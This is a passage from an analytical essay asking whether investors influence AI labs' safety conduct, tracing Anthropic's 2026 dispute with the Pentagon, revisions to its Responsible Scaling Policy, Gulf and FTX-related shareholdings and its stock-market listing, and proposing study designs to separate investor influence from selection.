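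Amazon was in a more awkward position. It had invested billions in Anthropic, which was also the largest user of its Trainium AI chips, but it also had dealings with the Pentagon to protect, because Anthropic's classified work for the government ran through Amazon's cloud service. Albergotti reported that Hegseth and Jassy had discussed Anthropic at a recent meeting and that Jassy had declined to take Anthropic's side. An industry association whose members include Amazon, Nvidia and OpenAI did write to Hegseth to express concern about the designation, without naming Anthropic.

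Anthropic's investors stayed silent in public. One told Albergotti that speaking up might make the administration angrier, and another said that Anthropic had asked investors to say nothing. Albergotti took the silence as a sign that they were not standing behind the company, but these accounts suggest other explanations. If Anthropic's managers requested the silence, the investors were doing what the lab wanted.

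Mathews spoke to six people who had invested in Anthropic and found them divided:

- Jacques Tohme, of the firm Amerocap, said he did not agree with Anthropic's position.
- J.D. Russell, of Alpha Funds, respected its position on both uses but was disappointed to see national security matters aired in public, and said that America's adversaries were pursuing such capabilities with far fewer constraints.
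- Alberto Emprin, of 3LB Seed Capital, had published an article in support of Amodei.
- Patrick Hable, of 3 Comma Capital, expected the dispute to help Anthropic overall, and thought Amodei had done the right thing even if it did not.

A fifth investor, who stayed anonymous, recalled how frightened Amodei was when he talked about the risks of AI at a dinner in 2023. This investor believed that large language models would never succeed unless people could trust them. The story is a small example of selection, since the investor heard Amodei's fears while Anthropic was raising money. It also shows how someone can back a cautious lab for commercial reasons.

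The views of six people are weak evidence of what more than 270 shareholders think, especially since people who agree to talk to a reporter may hold stronger views than the rest. Mathews also notes that the largest investors have the most influence, and the four she names run small firms. Reuters' sources seem to have been closer to the large investors, though most spoke anonymously. Judging from both reports, few investors wanted Anthropic to abandon its two bans, and many wanted a calmer dispute.

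### The dispute up to late 2026

Courts have since reached opposite conclusions about the government's actions. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic in a case about the government's wider measures. In April, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to suspend a separate designation that Hegseth had made under a law on supply-chain security. The court compared "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the military's need to secure AI technology during a conflict, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

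The two rulings spared Anthropic most of what its investors had feared. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, reported that Anthropic could not hold defence contracts while the cases continued but could work with other agencies. Defence contractors could not use Claude in work for the Pentagon, but they could use it elsewhere. The investors had mainly wanted to avoid a ban covering contractors' whole business. Anthropic achieved that by suing, whatever the investors' calls to Washington contributed.

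In August Lin went further and found that the designation in her case was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She called the government's record of its reasons "slim". Four weeks later, on 25 September, the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing tasks the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

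The Pentagon began dropping Anthropic's models without waiting for the courts, and by mid-June it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off them, Fortune (2026) reported. Hegseth wrote that his department had thrown Anthropic out "forever". By early October the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). The military had been using Claude to analyse intelligence through a system called Maven, and had to switch to other models.

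On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, listed the case as still open in mid-November. Anthropic has kept both bans.

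Investors have also kept funding Anthropic. In February, it had raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026), investors put in another $65 billion in late May, three months after the refusal, and valued the company at $900 billion before the new money, more than twice the February figure.

Anthropic warned the people who bought its shares in November that the dispute might continue to hurt it. In its prospectus, the company said that it could suffer "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and that customers may delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also warned of "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" over its views on safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic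 IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*).

### Why the refusal proves less than it seems to

Anthropic kept both bans while some of its investors complained, but this would show that the investors have no influence only if they had wanted the company to give up the bans. Suppose that keeping both bans is a 10 on the scale and that the investors' average preference was 9, since a few disagreed and most did not. Anthropic stayed at 10, only one point away, so a one-point error in judging what the investors wanted would change the answer completely. If their true average was 10, we can learn nothing about w from the refusal.

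Anthropic's tone and its willingness to negotiate are better tests, because investors clearly wanted both to change. Anthropic did move a little. Amodei told investors on 3 March that the company would keep working towards a solution, and talks with the Pentagon were continuing. A long internal memo then leaked, in which he criticised Altman and wrote that the public saw Anthropic "as the heroes". He soon apologised for its tone. A frustrated investor would have recommended the apology, but such a leak would embarrass any chief executive, and Amodei might have apologised anyway, on his lawyers' advice or because he had second thoughts. The talks don't prove much either, since Anthropic had its own reasons to want a settlement.

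The investors' comments about employees and customers suggest that Amodei may have changed what they wanted. They accepted that he could not retreat partly because his public stand had attracted supporters who would have felt betrayed. Claude had become the most downloaded free app in Apple's store, and sign-ups had reached a record. Backing down may therefore have been more harmful to the company than it would have been in January, and an investor who would have advised a quiet compromise before the dispute became public might reasonably have advised firmness afterwards.

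If investors care about staff and customers, it is also hard to tell whose influence led to the outcome. If Anthropic's employees had been indifferent to military use, investors would have had less reason to tolerate the refusal, and more of them might have pressed Amodei to accept the department's terms. The refusal may therefore be stronger evidence of employees' power than of investors' weakness.

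Holding firm also did Anthropic little financial harm. It lost a contract worth 1% of its revenue and then more than doubled in value. Investors could not have known this in early March, when the ban on contractors might have done serious damage, but Anthropic's revenue had already risen from a rate of $14 billion to $19 billion a year within a few weeks. Investors who are making money that quickly seldom challenge the managers responsible. If Claude's business customers had begun to leave, the investors might have pressed much harder, and the result would have been better evidence of whether investors shape a lab's safety conduct.

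Selection could explain the investors' restraint, since many of them had bought shares knowing what Amodei believed and so had little to object to when he acted on it. This explanation fits the investor who remembered the 2023 dinner, and perhaps Emprin and Hable. It fits Tohme less well, and it is hard to apply to Amazon, which had reasons to invest unrelated to Amodei's fears, including gaining a large customer for its chips. Anthropic's investors had plainly not all been chosen for their views on military AI.

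It also matters that no investor controlled Anthropic. Even those who disagreed most could only argue, sell their shares or refuse to buy more. Amazon might also have used Anthropic's dependence on it for computing as pressure, but the reports of March 2026 contain no sign that it threatened to, and doing so would have hurt its own sales of chips and cloud services.

If Amazon had owned Anthropic outright, Jassy could have made the decision himself. He reportedly chose not to defend Anthropic when Hegseth raised the subject, so he might well have accepted the department's terms to protect the rest of Amazon's government business. That is only a guess, because keeping quiet in a meeting is less risky than overruling the leaders of a lab whose employees might resign. But it suggests that Anthropic's freedom to refuse depended on having no single owner, even if it did not depend much on which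 investors it had.

Ownership is probably not the only reason DeepMind's founders lost and Anthropic's founders won, because the two disputes were about very different things. Google was defending its control of a lab that mattered a great deal to its future, and had every reason to use all its power. Anthropic's investors were worried about the trouble one customer could cause. Google might have let DeepMind turn down a contract worth 1% of its revenue, and Anthropic's investors would surely have fought harder if Amodei had proposed to stop selling Claude for a year.

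## Whether conduct changed when the investors changed

Comparing labs mixes the effect of their investors with every other difference between them. Following one lab while its investors change removes some of those differences. If investors influence a lab, its safety conduct should shift after its investors change. If investors only choose labs that already share their views, the lab's conduct should follow its founders and stay the same as long as the founders remain. Anthropic suits this test well because the same seven founders have stayed while its shareholders have gone from a few rich people worried about AI to technology companies, sovereign funds and stock market investors.

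The two predictions don't fully distinguish influence from selection. Founders can change their minds on their own, so a change in conduct doesn't rule out selection. They can also adjust their conduct to attract investors, so investors can influence a lab before they invest in it.

### Anthropic's investors and its scaling policy

FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, became a large shareholder in Anthropic through its second funding round, in 2022. Google and the venture firm Spark Capital followed in early 2023. Later that year Amazon committed $4 billion and Google another $2 billion, according to Coinspeaker's *FTX Offloads Two-Thirds of Anthropic Stake for $884M amid Bankruptcy Proceedings*. Lightspeed led a round in March 2025, and Iconiq led the next in September, which Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined. Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest that November.

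In 2021 Amodei welcomed investors who supported Anthropic's mission. By May 2026 six investment firms were co-leading a $65 billion round in the company. One was Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC (2026). In its announcement, Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, said the money would help Anthropic serve "historic demand", stay at the research frontier and bring Claude to more workplaces.

The best dated record of Anthropic's conduct over these years is its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic lists the date each version took effect, and the table shows those dates beside the changes in investors.

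| When | New or larger investors | Scaling policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 to mid-2023 | Tallinn and others; FTX; Google; Spark Capital | None yet |
| September–October 2023 | Amazon (September); Google again (October) | Version 1.0 (19 September) |
| March 2024 | Buyers of FTX's shares | No change |
| October–November 2024 | Amazon again (November) | Version 2.0 (15 October) |
| March–May 2025 | Lightspeed (March) | Versions 2.1 (31 March) and 2.2 (14 May) |
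| September–November 2025 | Iconiq, Qatar (September); Microsoft, Nvidia (November) | No change |
| February 2026 | $30 billion round | Version 3.0 (24 February) |
| April–July 2026 | $65 billion round (May) | Versions 3.1 to 3.4 (2 April, 29 April, 26 May, 8 July) |

Anthropic had no Responsible Scaling Policy in 2021 and 2022, when safety-motivated investors mattered most. It published the first version six days before Amazon announced its investment. These dates don't fit a simple account in which growth-focused investors weakened the policy. Anthropic may have wanted to commit itself publicly before it received Amazon's money, which would mean its founders expected the investment to have some influence. The timing may also be a coincidence.

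The policy's central promise was not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still included that promise, which lasted until February 2026. By then Google, Amazon, Lightspeed, Qatar, Microsoft and Nvidia had all invested.

Anthropic loosened several smaller rules in the meantime. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six. It admitted that it had finished its latest tests three days late, and said the shorter interval had led to rushed work. Not every change loosened the rules, since the same revision added a threshold for models that could speed up AI research. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before its models reached the level below.

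In May 2025, the month Anthropic first applied its security standard to a model, it narrowed the list of thieves the standard required it to stop. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated employees working for a foreign state, and the change excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that few employees could steal a model, and that the main danger from chemical and biological weapons came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model.

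This last change came two months after Lightspeed's round, but Lightspeed had no obvious reason to want it. A stolen model is a loss to shareholders, and an investor who thought about insiders would probably have asked for more protection against them. The change saved money and trouble for Anthropic's managers, who had a standard to meet that month.

### The rewrite of February 2026

Version 3.0 was a much larger change. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it no longer promises to follow those recommendations alone. The introduction to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

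Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) also introduced an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors. In the current wording, Anthropic will delay a model that could automate AI research if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model and lacks a strong argument that the risk is contained. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety and Anthropic's own precautions are worse than theirs.

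Suppose that Anthropic and one rival both expect to finish such a model next spring, and neither has adequate safeguards. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic had promised to stop. Under the 2026 policy, it makes no such promise if the rival is close behind and can't make a strong case for safety either, which is when the promise would be hardest to keep. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider stopping.

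Anthropic took on new duties in return. It must publish reports on the risks of its models every three to six months and, for its most capable models, submit them to outside reviewers. It also publishes a list of safety goals with target dates. These goals aren't binding, but according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company finished one of them, an automated system for finding ways around its own safeguards, in October 2026, almost three months early.

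Critics have focused on the dropped promise. The Safety Index reviewer who thought Anthropic had undermined safety frameworks across the industry was writing about this retreat. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), is more sympathetic. It favours honesty about constraints over commitments that a company won't follow, but raises the concern that other labs will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Tallinn gives money to the centre, but this doesn't obviously bias it in either direction, since he is both an Anthropic shareholder and an advocate of stricter rules.

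In announcing the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Claude passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't establish that it was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before they finished.
- Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation.
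- One company might be unable to meet the highest standards alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable states "currently not possible".

Investors do not appear among these reasons. That is weak evidence that they played no part, because a company that had weakened a safety promise to please its shareholders would be unlikely to say so. The third reason is a real one, since no company can install security that doesn't exist yet. But it justifies giving up a particular standard of security more than it justifies continuing to train models without it. Under the old policy, a company that couldn't protect a dangerous model was supposed to stop. Anthropic's argument against stopping is the argument from competition, that careless developers would then set the pace.

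Anthropic may also have been preparing to sell shares to the public. It filed its prospectus eight months later, and a public promise to stop work on its main product under certain conditions would have been awkward to explain to buyers. If so, prospective investors influenced the policy before they owned any shares. No document supports this, and the timing would have been the same if Anthropic's managers had reconsidered the promise only because they might soon have to keep it.

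The later revisions tightened the policy in some ways and loosened it in others. In April 2026, 15 days after appointees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust became a majority on the board, Anthropic gave the trust the power to approve the outside reviewers. The change in who controlled the company may therefore have tightened the policy slightly. In July Anthropic narrowed access to the full risk reports from all staff with ordinary clearance to a group of at least 200 employees. It also committed to disclosing when it cuts material from the public version.

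### Amodei's memo on Gulf money

In his leaked 2025 memo, Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek funding from the Emirates and Qatar, and admitted that taking it would "enrich dictators". WIRED obtained the memo, and The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quotes it. Amodei wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He had earlier argued that democracies needed to be able to set the terms on which powerful AI arrived.

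American Bazaar reports that Anthropic had previously declined Saudi money but now needed Gulf capital to stay competitive. "I really wish we weren't in this position, but we are," Amodei wrote in the memo. He lowered his standard for accepting money as his need for it grew, and nothing in the memo suggests that he had come to think better of the governments concerned.

Anthropic's founders had less freedom to choose investors who shared their views as they needed more money. In 2021 they wanted $124 million and could be choosy about where it came from. By 2025 they wanted billions, and few people worried about AI risk have that much to invest. As a lab's needs grow, its investors become weaker evidence of what its founders believe, so selection better explains Anthropic's first round than its later ones.

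The memo also complicates any test based on dates. Amodei changed his position before Qatar's fund bought its shares, so the fund's ownership can't have caused the change, but he made it to get the money. Someone who looked only at when an authoritarian state became a shareholder might expect Anthropic's standards to fall afterwards, although the company had already lowered one of them to let the state invest.

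If Amodei was right that investors gain soft power even when he refuses their conditions, that power should affect decisions that matter to Gulf governments, such as where Anthropic builds data centres or what it says about exporting chips, but is unlikely to affect a policy on biological weapons.

### FTX's stake

Anthropic and most of its investors chose each other, so testing whether investors shape its safety conduct requires a natural experiment, an event that changes a lab's investors for reasons unrelated to that conduct. FTX's bankruptcy comes closest to being one.

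In 2022, FTX paid $500 million for about 8% of Anthropic through a subsidiary called Clifton Bay, according to Unchained, which misdates the purchase to 2021. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was also a major donor to work on AI risk, so he counts at least partly as a safety-motivated investor. FTX collapsed in November 2022 because it had misused its customers' money, which was unrelated to how carefully Anthropic tested its models.

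FTX's bankruptcy administrators had to raise cash for its creditors. In March 2024 they agreed to sell two-thirds of FTX's Anthropic stake, 29.5 million shares, to 24 buyers for $884 million, as reported in The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million*. At that price, about $30 a share, the whole stake was worth $1.33 billion, more than two and a half times what FTX had paid.

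| Buyer | Shares | Price |
|---|---|---|
| ATIC Third International Investment | 16.6 million | about $500 million |
| Jane Street | 3.3 million | about $100 million |
| Funds managed by Fidelity | nearly 1.5 million | over $44 million |
| 21 others | about 8 million | about $240 million |

Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares* reports that ATIC is linked to Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund. ATIC bought 56% of the shares on sale, or at most 3% of Anthropic. An investor tied to a Gulf government therefore held Anthropic stock more than a year before Amodei's memo, although its money went to FTX's creditors rather than to Anthropic. Several of FTX's leaders had once worked at the trading firm Jane Street, whose head of quantitative research, Craig Falls, bought another $20 million of shares for himself.

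The sale moved a block of Anthropic shares from Bankman-Fried, a donor to AI safety, to buyers who mostly wanted a return, for reasons that had nothing to do with safety. Comparing Anthropic's conduct before and after the sale would be a better test of investor influence if the shares had carried votes. Without votes, both Bankman-Fried and the buyers could influence Anthropic only informally. If the sale made no difference, that would suggest that a minority shareholder without votes has little sway, which few people doubted.

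March 2024 is also the wrong date to look at. Bankman-Fried lost whatever influence he had when FTX collapsed 16 months earlier, and the administrators who replaced him had no interest in AI policy. Any effect of losing him should have started in November 2022, the same month that OpenAI released ChatGPT. Anthropic put Claude on sale the following March. If Anthropic became less cautious, ChatGPT's success is a much more obvious reason than the loss of a sympathetic shareholder.

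The buyers were not a random sample either. CNBC reported at the time that the refusal of Saudi money mentioned by American Bazaar concerned these shares. Anthropic could therefore keep out at least some buyers it disliked, so the sale involved founder-side selection even though bankruptcy had forced it.

FTX's collapse probably affected Anthropic more by changing who funded its later rounds than through the shares FTX owned. Bankman-Fried had supplied most of the money in Anthropic's second round and might have led the third. After his fall, no other safety-motivated investor was ready to invest that much, and Google, Spark and Amazon supplied the money in 2023. The kind of investor Anthropic depended on had changed greatly, and largely by accident. It is still hard to learn much from this change, because Anthropic's needs soon outgrew even Bankman-Fried's apparent fortune, and it would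 have had to turn to the technology companies sooner or later. His disgrace also damaged the reputation of the donors and researchers around him, which could have affected Anthropic regardless of who owned its shares.

### Listing on the stock market

A stock-market listing changes a lab's investors more thoroughly than any private round. Anthropic (2026) announced its filing on 26 October, and the shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. The company raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and sales of further shares later brought the total to $93.5 billion. Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that the shares closed their first day at just over $97, 17% above the offer price.

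OpenAI is following more slowly. It confidentially filed preliminary IPO papers in June 2026 (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). In August, its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that it would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). In November, Brockman also said the company expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

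The gap between the two listings is useful, because for a year or so one lab will have public shareholders and its closest rival won't. The three explanations lead to different expectations:

| Explanation | Anthropic from November 2026 | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | Delays become rarer or shorter, perhaps starting before the listing | The same change, about a year later |
| Selection | No change while the same people run it | No change while the same people run it |
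| Founders and competition | Changes follow rivals' releases or the founders' own views | Changes at about the same time as Anthropic if competition is the cause |

An index fund buys a company because the company is in the index, whatever its founders think about AI, so a stock market listing can bring Anthropic shareholders who did not choose it for its views. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic makes stock market debut*, expects many Americans to own Anthropic indirectly over time through such funds in their pension plans. The funds' arrival is a good test of whether Anthropic needs like-minded shareholders to stay careful. It would show little about what determined shareholders could make Anthropic do, because the funds have little say and the founders can outvote them.

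The first evidence came on 30 November, 11 days after the listing, when Anthropic announced that it would hold back its next model for six weeks to strengthen its safeguards against unauthorised hacking. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that Amodei said he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes the delay as a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

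This early conduct fits poorly with the idea that public shareholders had made Anthropic less willing to delay. The lab had also acted more cautiously than its weakened policy seems to have required. Someone who read only the policy would have concluded that Anthropic became less careful during 2026, though its release dates might have led them to the opposite conclusion.

But Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the shares rose on the news. Shareholders who welcome a delay give managers no reason to avoid one, so the episode can't show what Anthropic would do if they objected. The rise is also hard to interpret, because buyers may have valued the caution or taken the delay as a sign that the model was unusually powerful. The stock had opened at $111.50 on its first day and closed about 13% lower, so one jump doesn't mean much. A much better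 test would come in January if Anthropic extended the delay while a rival released a stronger model and Anthropic's shares fell.

Listing on a stock exchange changes a company's legal duties as well as its shareholders. A listed company must disclose its main risks, and investors can sue it if it misleads them. Anthropic might therefore publish more about dangerous models, and score better on safety ratings, because of securities law rather than its shareholders' wishes. It might also make fewer promises about safety, since a broken promise could now lead to a lawsuit.

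### Everything else that changed

When Anthropic wrote its first scaling policy in 2023, Claude was a chatbot. The policy's promise to stop applied to models that Anthropic didn't expect for several generations, so it barely constrained the company at the time. By the time Anthropic rewrote the policy three years later, Claude could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks by itself, and the promise was about to apply. Any lab might have reconsidered at that point, whoever its investors were.

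Government policy changed too. California, New York and the European Union began to require published safety frameworks, which made a voluntary one less distinctive, while the US federal government turned against regulation. Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum over military uses of Claude on 24 February 2026, the day version 3.0 of the policy took effect. The policy doesn't cover those uses, and a rewrite of that length must have taken longer than a day. A $30 billion funding round took place in the same month, so timing alone can't show whether the Pentagon or investors caused the change.

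The idea of a scaling policy did not come from Anthropic's shareholders. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who worked on the idea in 2023 with the AI testing organisation METR, describes the policy's original purpose as making developers treat safety measures as urgent. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's. The three labs had very different owners, which suggests that a shared cause led them to adopt these frameworks.

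Staff and outside critics also put pressure on Anthropic before the November delay. The Center for AI Safety's September newsletter reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned that month, warning that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Nolan wrote that Anthropic faced mounting criticism from an AI safety community it had once counted as its closest ally. Amodei's own explanation, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), goes back further, dating his work on AI's risks to 2016. He argues that much depends on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold back a model when something looks wrong, and he wants the law to require it of everyone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, discusses OpenAI's wish to pace development as well. If both labs slow down while only one has public shareholders, the listing is probably not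 the reason.

Funding rounds were so frequent that a policy change was likely to come soon after one even if the two were unrelated. Of the 35 months between September 2023 and July 2026, 24 (69%) either contained one of the investor changes in the table above or fell within two months after one. Seven of the eight revisions since version 1.0 were made in those months. If revisions were unrelated to investor changes, there would still be about a 23% chance of seven or more falling in those months. The true chance is probably higher, because this calculation treats the four small revisions after version 3.0 as separate decisions when they were mostly corrections to it.

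A longer record wouldn't solve the problem, because the same cause can bring in new investors and change a lab's conduct. Each new model costs more to train than the last. A lab that wants to stay at the frontier has to raise more money, including from people it would once have turned away, and is less able to promise that it will stop development. Its investors and its promises would then change in the same years even if no investor mentioned safety.

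## Studies that could separate the two explanations

Rising costs can bring in new investors and weaken a lab's safety promises in the same years. To isolate the investors' effect, researchers need a comparison between cases in which costs rose equally, or one in which the investors changed for reasons other than rising costs. Five kinds of study could provide such a comparison, using records that already exist or that someone could start keeping. None seems to be under way for the largest labs.

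| Study | Comparison | If investors influence labs | If investors and labs only select each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' early statements | Labs with different investors whose founders sounded equally worried before raising money | Safety-backed labs still behave more carefully | The gap disappears |
| Near misses | Labs that took an investor's money and labs that almost did | The two groups differ after the deal | They go on behaving alike |
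| Outside shocks | A lab whose voting shareholders change by accident and labs whose shareholders stay the same | The lab's conduct shifts relative to the others | It moves with the others |
| Contracts | Decisions an investor can block and decisions it can't | The investor gets its way more often where it has rights | Its rights make no difference |
| Forecasts | Predictions made before a listing and what the lab does afterwards | Conduct moves towards what the new shareholders want | Conduct stays the same while the same people run the lab |

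### What founders said before they had investors

Talks, essays, interviews and emails from before a lab's first funding show how worried its founders were about AI safety when they had no shareholders to please. Two or more people could score that worry from 0 to 10, without being told who later invested. Researchers would then compare the later safety conduct of labs whose founders had similar scores but different investors.

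Suppose they do this for 40 companies, with these invented results:

| Founders | Safety-motivated investors | Other investors |
|---|---|---|
| Worried | 15 companies, average conduct score 62 | 5 companies, average 58 |
| Unworried | 5 companies, average 44 | 15 companies, average 40 |

The 20 companies with safety-motivated investors average 57.5 and the other 20 average 44.5, a gap of 13 points. But among companies with similar founders, the gap is only 4 points. The other 9 points arise because founders who worried about safety mostly ended up with investors who shared that worry.

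The study would overstate influence if investors knew something about the founders that the scorers didn't, such as what was in the private document that shaped Wei Dai's view of Dario Amodei. If all the founders sound worried and safety-motivated investors pick the sincere ones, the remaining 4 points that the study attributes to influence also come from selection.

Scorers could reduce this problem by giving more weight to what founders gave up than to what they said. *The Role of Ethics in AI Startup Product Development* (Impink, 2024) reports a survey of 376 AI startups. Companies with a written ethics policy did not raise more money afterwards, but companies that had made sacrifices, such as dropping training data or turning down business, did. Investors may have given more weight to the sacrifices than to the policies. But companies doing well enough to turn customers away might have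 attracted money anyway.

The conduct scores need the same care, or founders who talk well will score well on both measures. Stelling and colleagues scored safety frameworks partly on whether the company had a strong "tone from the top", and one company got a quarter of the marks for this because of two sentences about the benefits and dangers of AI. A study of founders' statements should leave out criteria like that and use release dates, test results and whether companies kept their promises.

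A still better study would ask founders about risk before anyone knows which of them will matter. France already surveys a large sample of its new entrepreneurs every four years. This let Lyonnet and Stern study companies that never got venture money alongside those that did. Given two companies, one of them with venture backing, their model identified the backed one 77% of the time, mostly from the founder's age, education and gender. A few questions about AI risk in a survey like this would record many founders' views before investors had any reason to reward those views.

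### Deals that almost happened

Suppose a venture firm invests when at least three of its five partners vote in favour. A lab that wins by three votes to two probably looked about as promising as one that loses by the same margin. If enough labs fell on each side, researchers could follow both groups and attribute later differences in their conduct to the firm's influence.

The data are hard to get because, as Ebrahimian and Zhang point out, standard databases record only completed deals. Researchers would need investors' own files, including votes and the reasons for them. The Chicago firm that let economists study its 8,815 possible deals shows that such access is possible, at least for small startups. Lawsuits and biographies occasionally reveal other deals that almost happened, such as the $1 billion that Reid Hoffman pledged towards an independent DeepMind.

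A deal can also fail for a reason that affects conduct. If founders walked away because the investor wanted faster releases, the labs that took the money will have more compliant founders than the labs that refused it. The effect of the founders' stubbornness would then look like the effect of avoiding that investor. Deals that collapsed for unrelated reasons, such as a partner falling ill or a fund running short of cash, would be much more useful, though there can't be many.

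Researchers also need to know who funded the labs that an investor narrowly turned down. A lab that Sequoia turns down may get money from Lightspeed a month later, and comparing it with a lab that Sequoia funded would then not measure the effect of venture investors as a group.

A study could also compare companies that wanted to list on the stock market but waited for calmer conditions with those that went ahead, since neither group controlled the market. But KSL's *Analysis-Anthropic IPO stands alone as AI market jitters sideline others* (2026) reported in October that a once-full autumn calendar of technology listings had shrunk to Anthropic alone, and one company is not enough for a study. A fall in AI shares may also change how labs behave, whether or not they have listed, by making it harder to raise their next round.

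An experiment could measure selection. Ebrahimian and Zhang had real investors rate invented startups, and someone could repeat this with invented AI labs. Half the profiles would include a founder's promise to hold back any model that failed a safety test, and the profiles would otherwise be the same on average. If safety-motivated investors didn't favour the labs with the promise, it would be hard to argue that they deliberately pick careful founders. The experiment would not measure how investors affect a lab once they own part of it.

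### Shareholders who change by accident

The best natural experiments are events unrelated to a lab that change who holds its voting shares or how those shareholders want to vote. An investor's bankruptcy or forced sale qualifies if the shares carry votes, which FTX's shares in Anthropic did not.

Venture funds provide more regular shocks because they must return money to their own investors after a limited period, often about ten years. Bhattacharya and Ince (2012), in *Last Exit Before Toll*, found that companies went public or were sold sooner when the fund backing them was near its end. An ageing fund might also want a lab to release a model early, to make the lab more attractive to buyers. Votes and board seats matter here because a director appointed by the fund has to serve both the fund and the company. *Conflicting Fiduciary Duties and Fire Sales of VC-backed Start-ups* explains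 that such directors have powerful financial incentives to maximise the fund's value, and that the sales maturing funds push for are likely to be rushed.

Economists usually analyse shocks like these with a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change at the affected company with the change elsewhere. Suppose a careful investor goes bankrupt and a growth-focused firm buys its voting shares in a lab. Over the next year the lab's safety score falls from 60 to 50, while the average score of comparison labs falls from 45 to 41. The estimated effect is:

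(50 − 60) − (41 − 45) = −10 − (−4) = −6

On this estimate, the new shareholder lowered the lab's score by 6 points, and the other 4 points of the fall came from whatever lowered scores at all the labs, such as fiercer competition. The comparison labs started 15 points lower, but that doesn't affect the estimate because the method uses only the changes in scores.

The estimate is right only if the lab's score would have fallen by 4 points, like the others', without the change in shareholders. Nobody can observe whether it would have. If careful labs have more to lose from competition, this lab's score might have fallen by 7 points anyway, and the new shareholder's effect would be −3. Evidence that the scores moved together in earlier years would make the assumption more plausible without proving it, but raters have scored AI labs for only a few years, so there is little history to check.

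Rivals' reactions can distort the result in the other direction. If the comparison labs cut their own testing because the first lab had cut its testing, they no longer show what would have happened without the shock. Suppose 2 points of their 4-point fall came from this reaction. Without it, they would have fallen by only 2 points, so the new shareholder's true effect was −10 − (−2) = −8.

Shocks from ageing funds have a further weakness, because a fund's remaining life may affect which companies it chooses. Barrot (2014) used data on 3,435 funds to test whether a fund's remaining life predicts how mature its companies are. If older funds prefer companies that are nearly ready to sell, the labs they back will differ from the start from those backed by younger funds. Following the same lab as its fund ages avoids much of this problem, although the lab's own ageing could also affect its conduct.

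Technology companies that invest in labs have no such deadline, but their spare cash varies. The economist Daisy Wang studied corporate investors using changes in the parent company's cash flow that came from business lines unrelated to the startup's industry. For example, a bad year in Amazon's retail business might leave it with less money for Anthropic. Researchers would have to use the retail results separately, because Anthropic now affects Amazon's total profit. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon booked $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains from its Anthropic stake in the first quarter of 2026 alone. Such a study would test only the influence of Amazon's money, since its shares in Anthropic have no votes.

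### What the contracts allow

A researcher could list a lab's main decisions, such as releasing a model, rewriting the safety policy, issuing shares and replacing the chief executive. For each, they would record who can block it, who can force it and what money depends on it. Charters, listing documents and court exhibits contain much of this information. The researcher could then compare, within one lab, the decisions an investor could block with those it couldn't, which avoids the problem that different labs have different founders.

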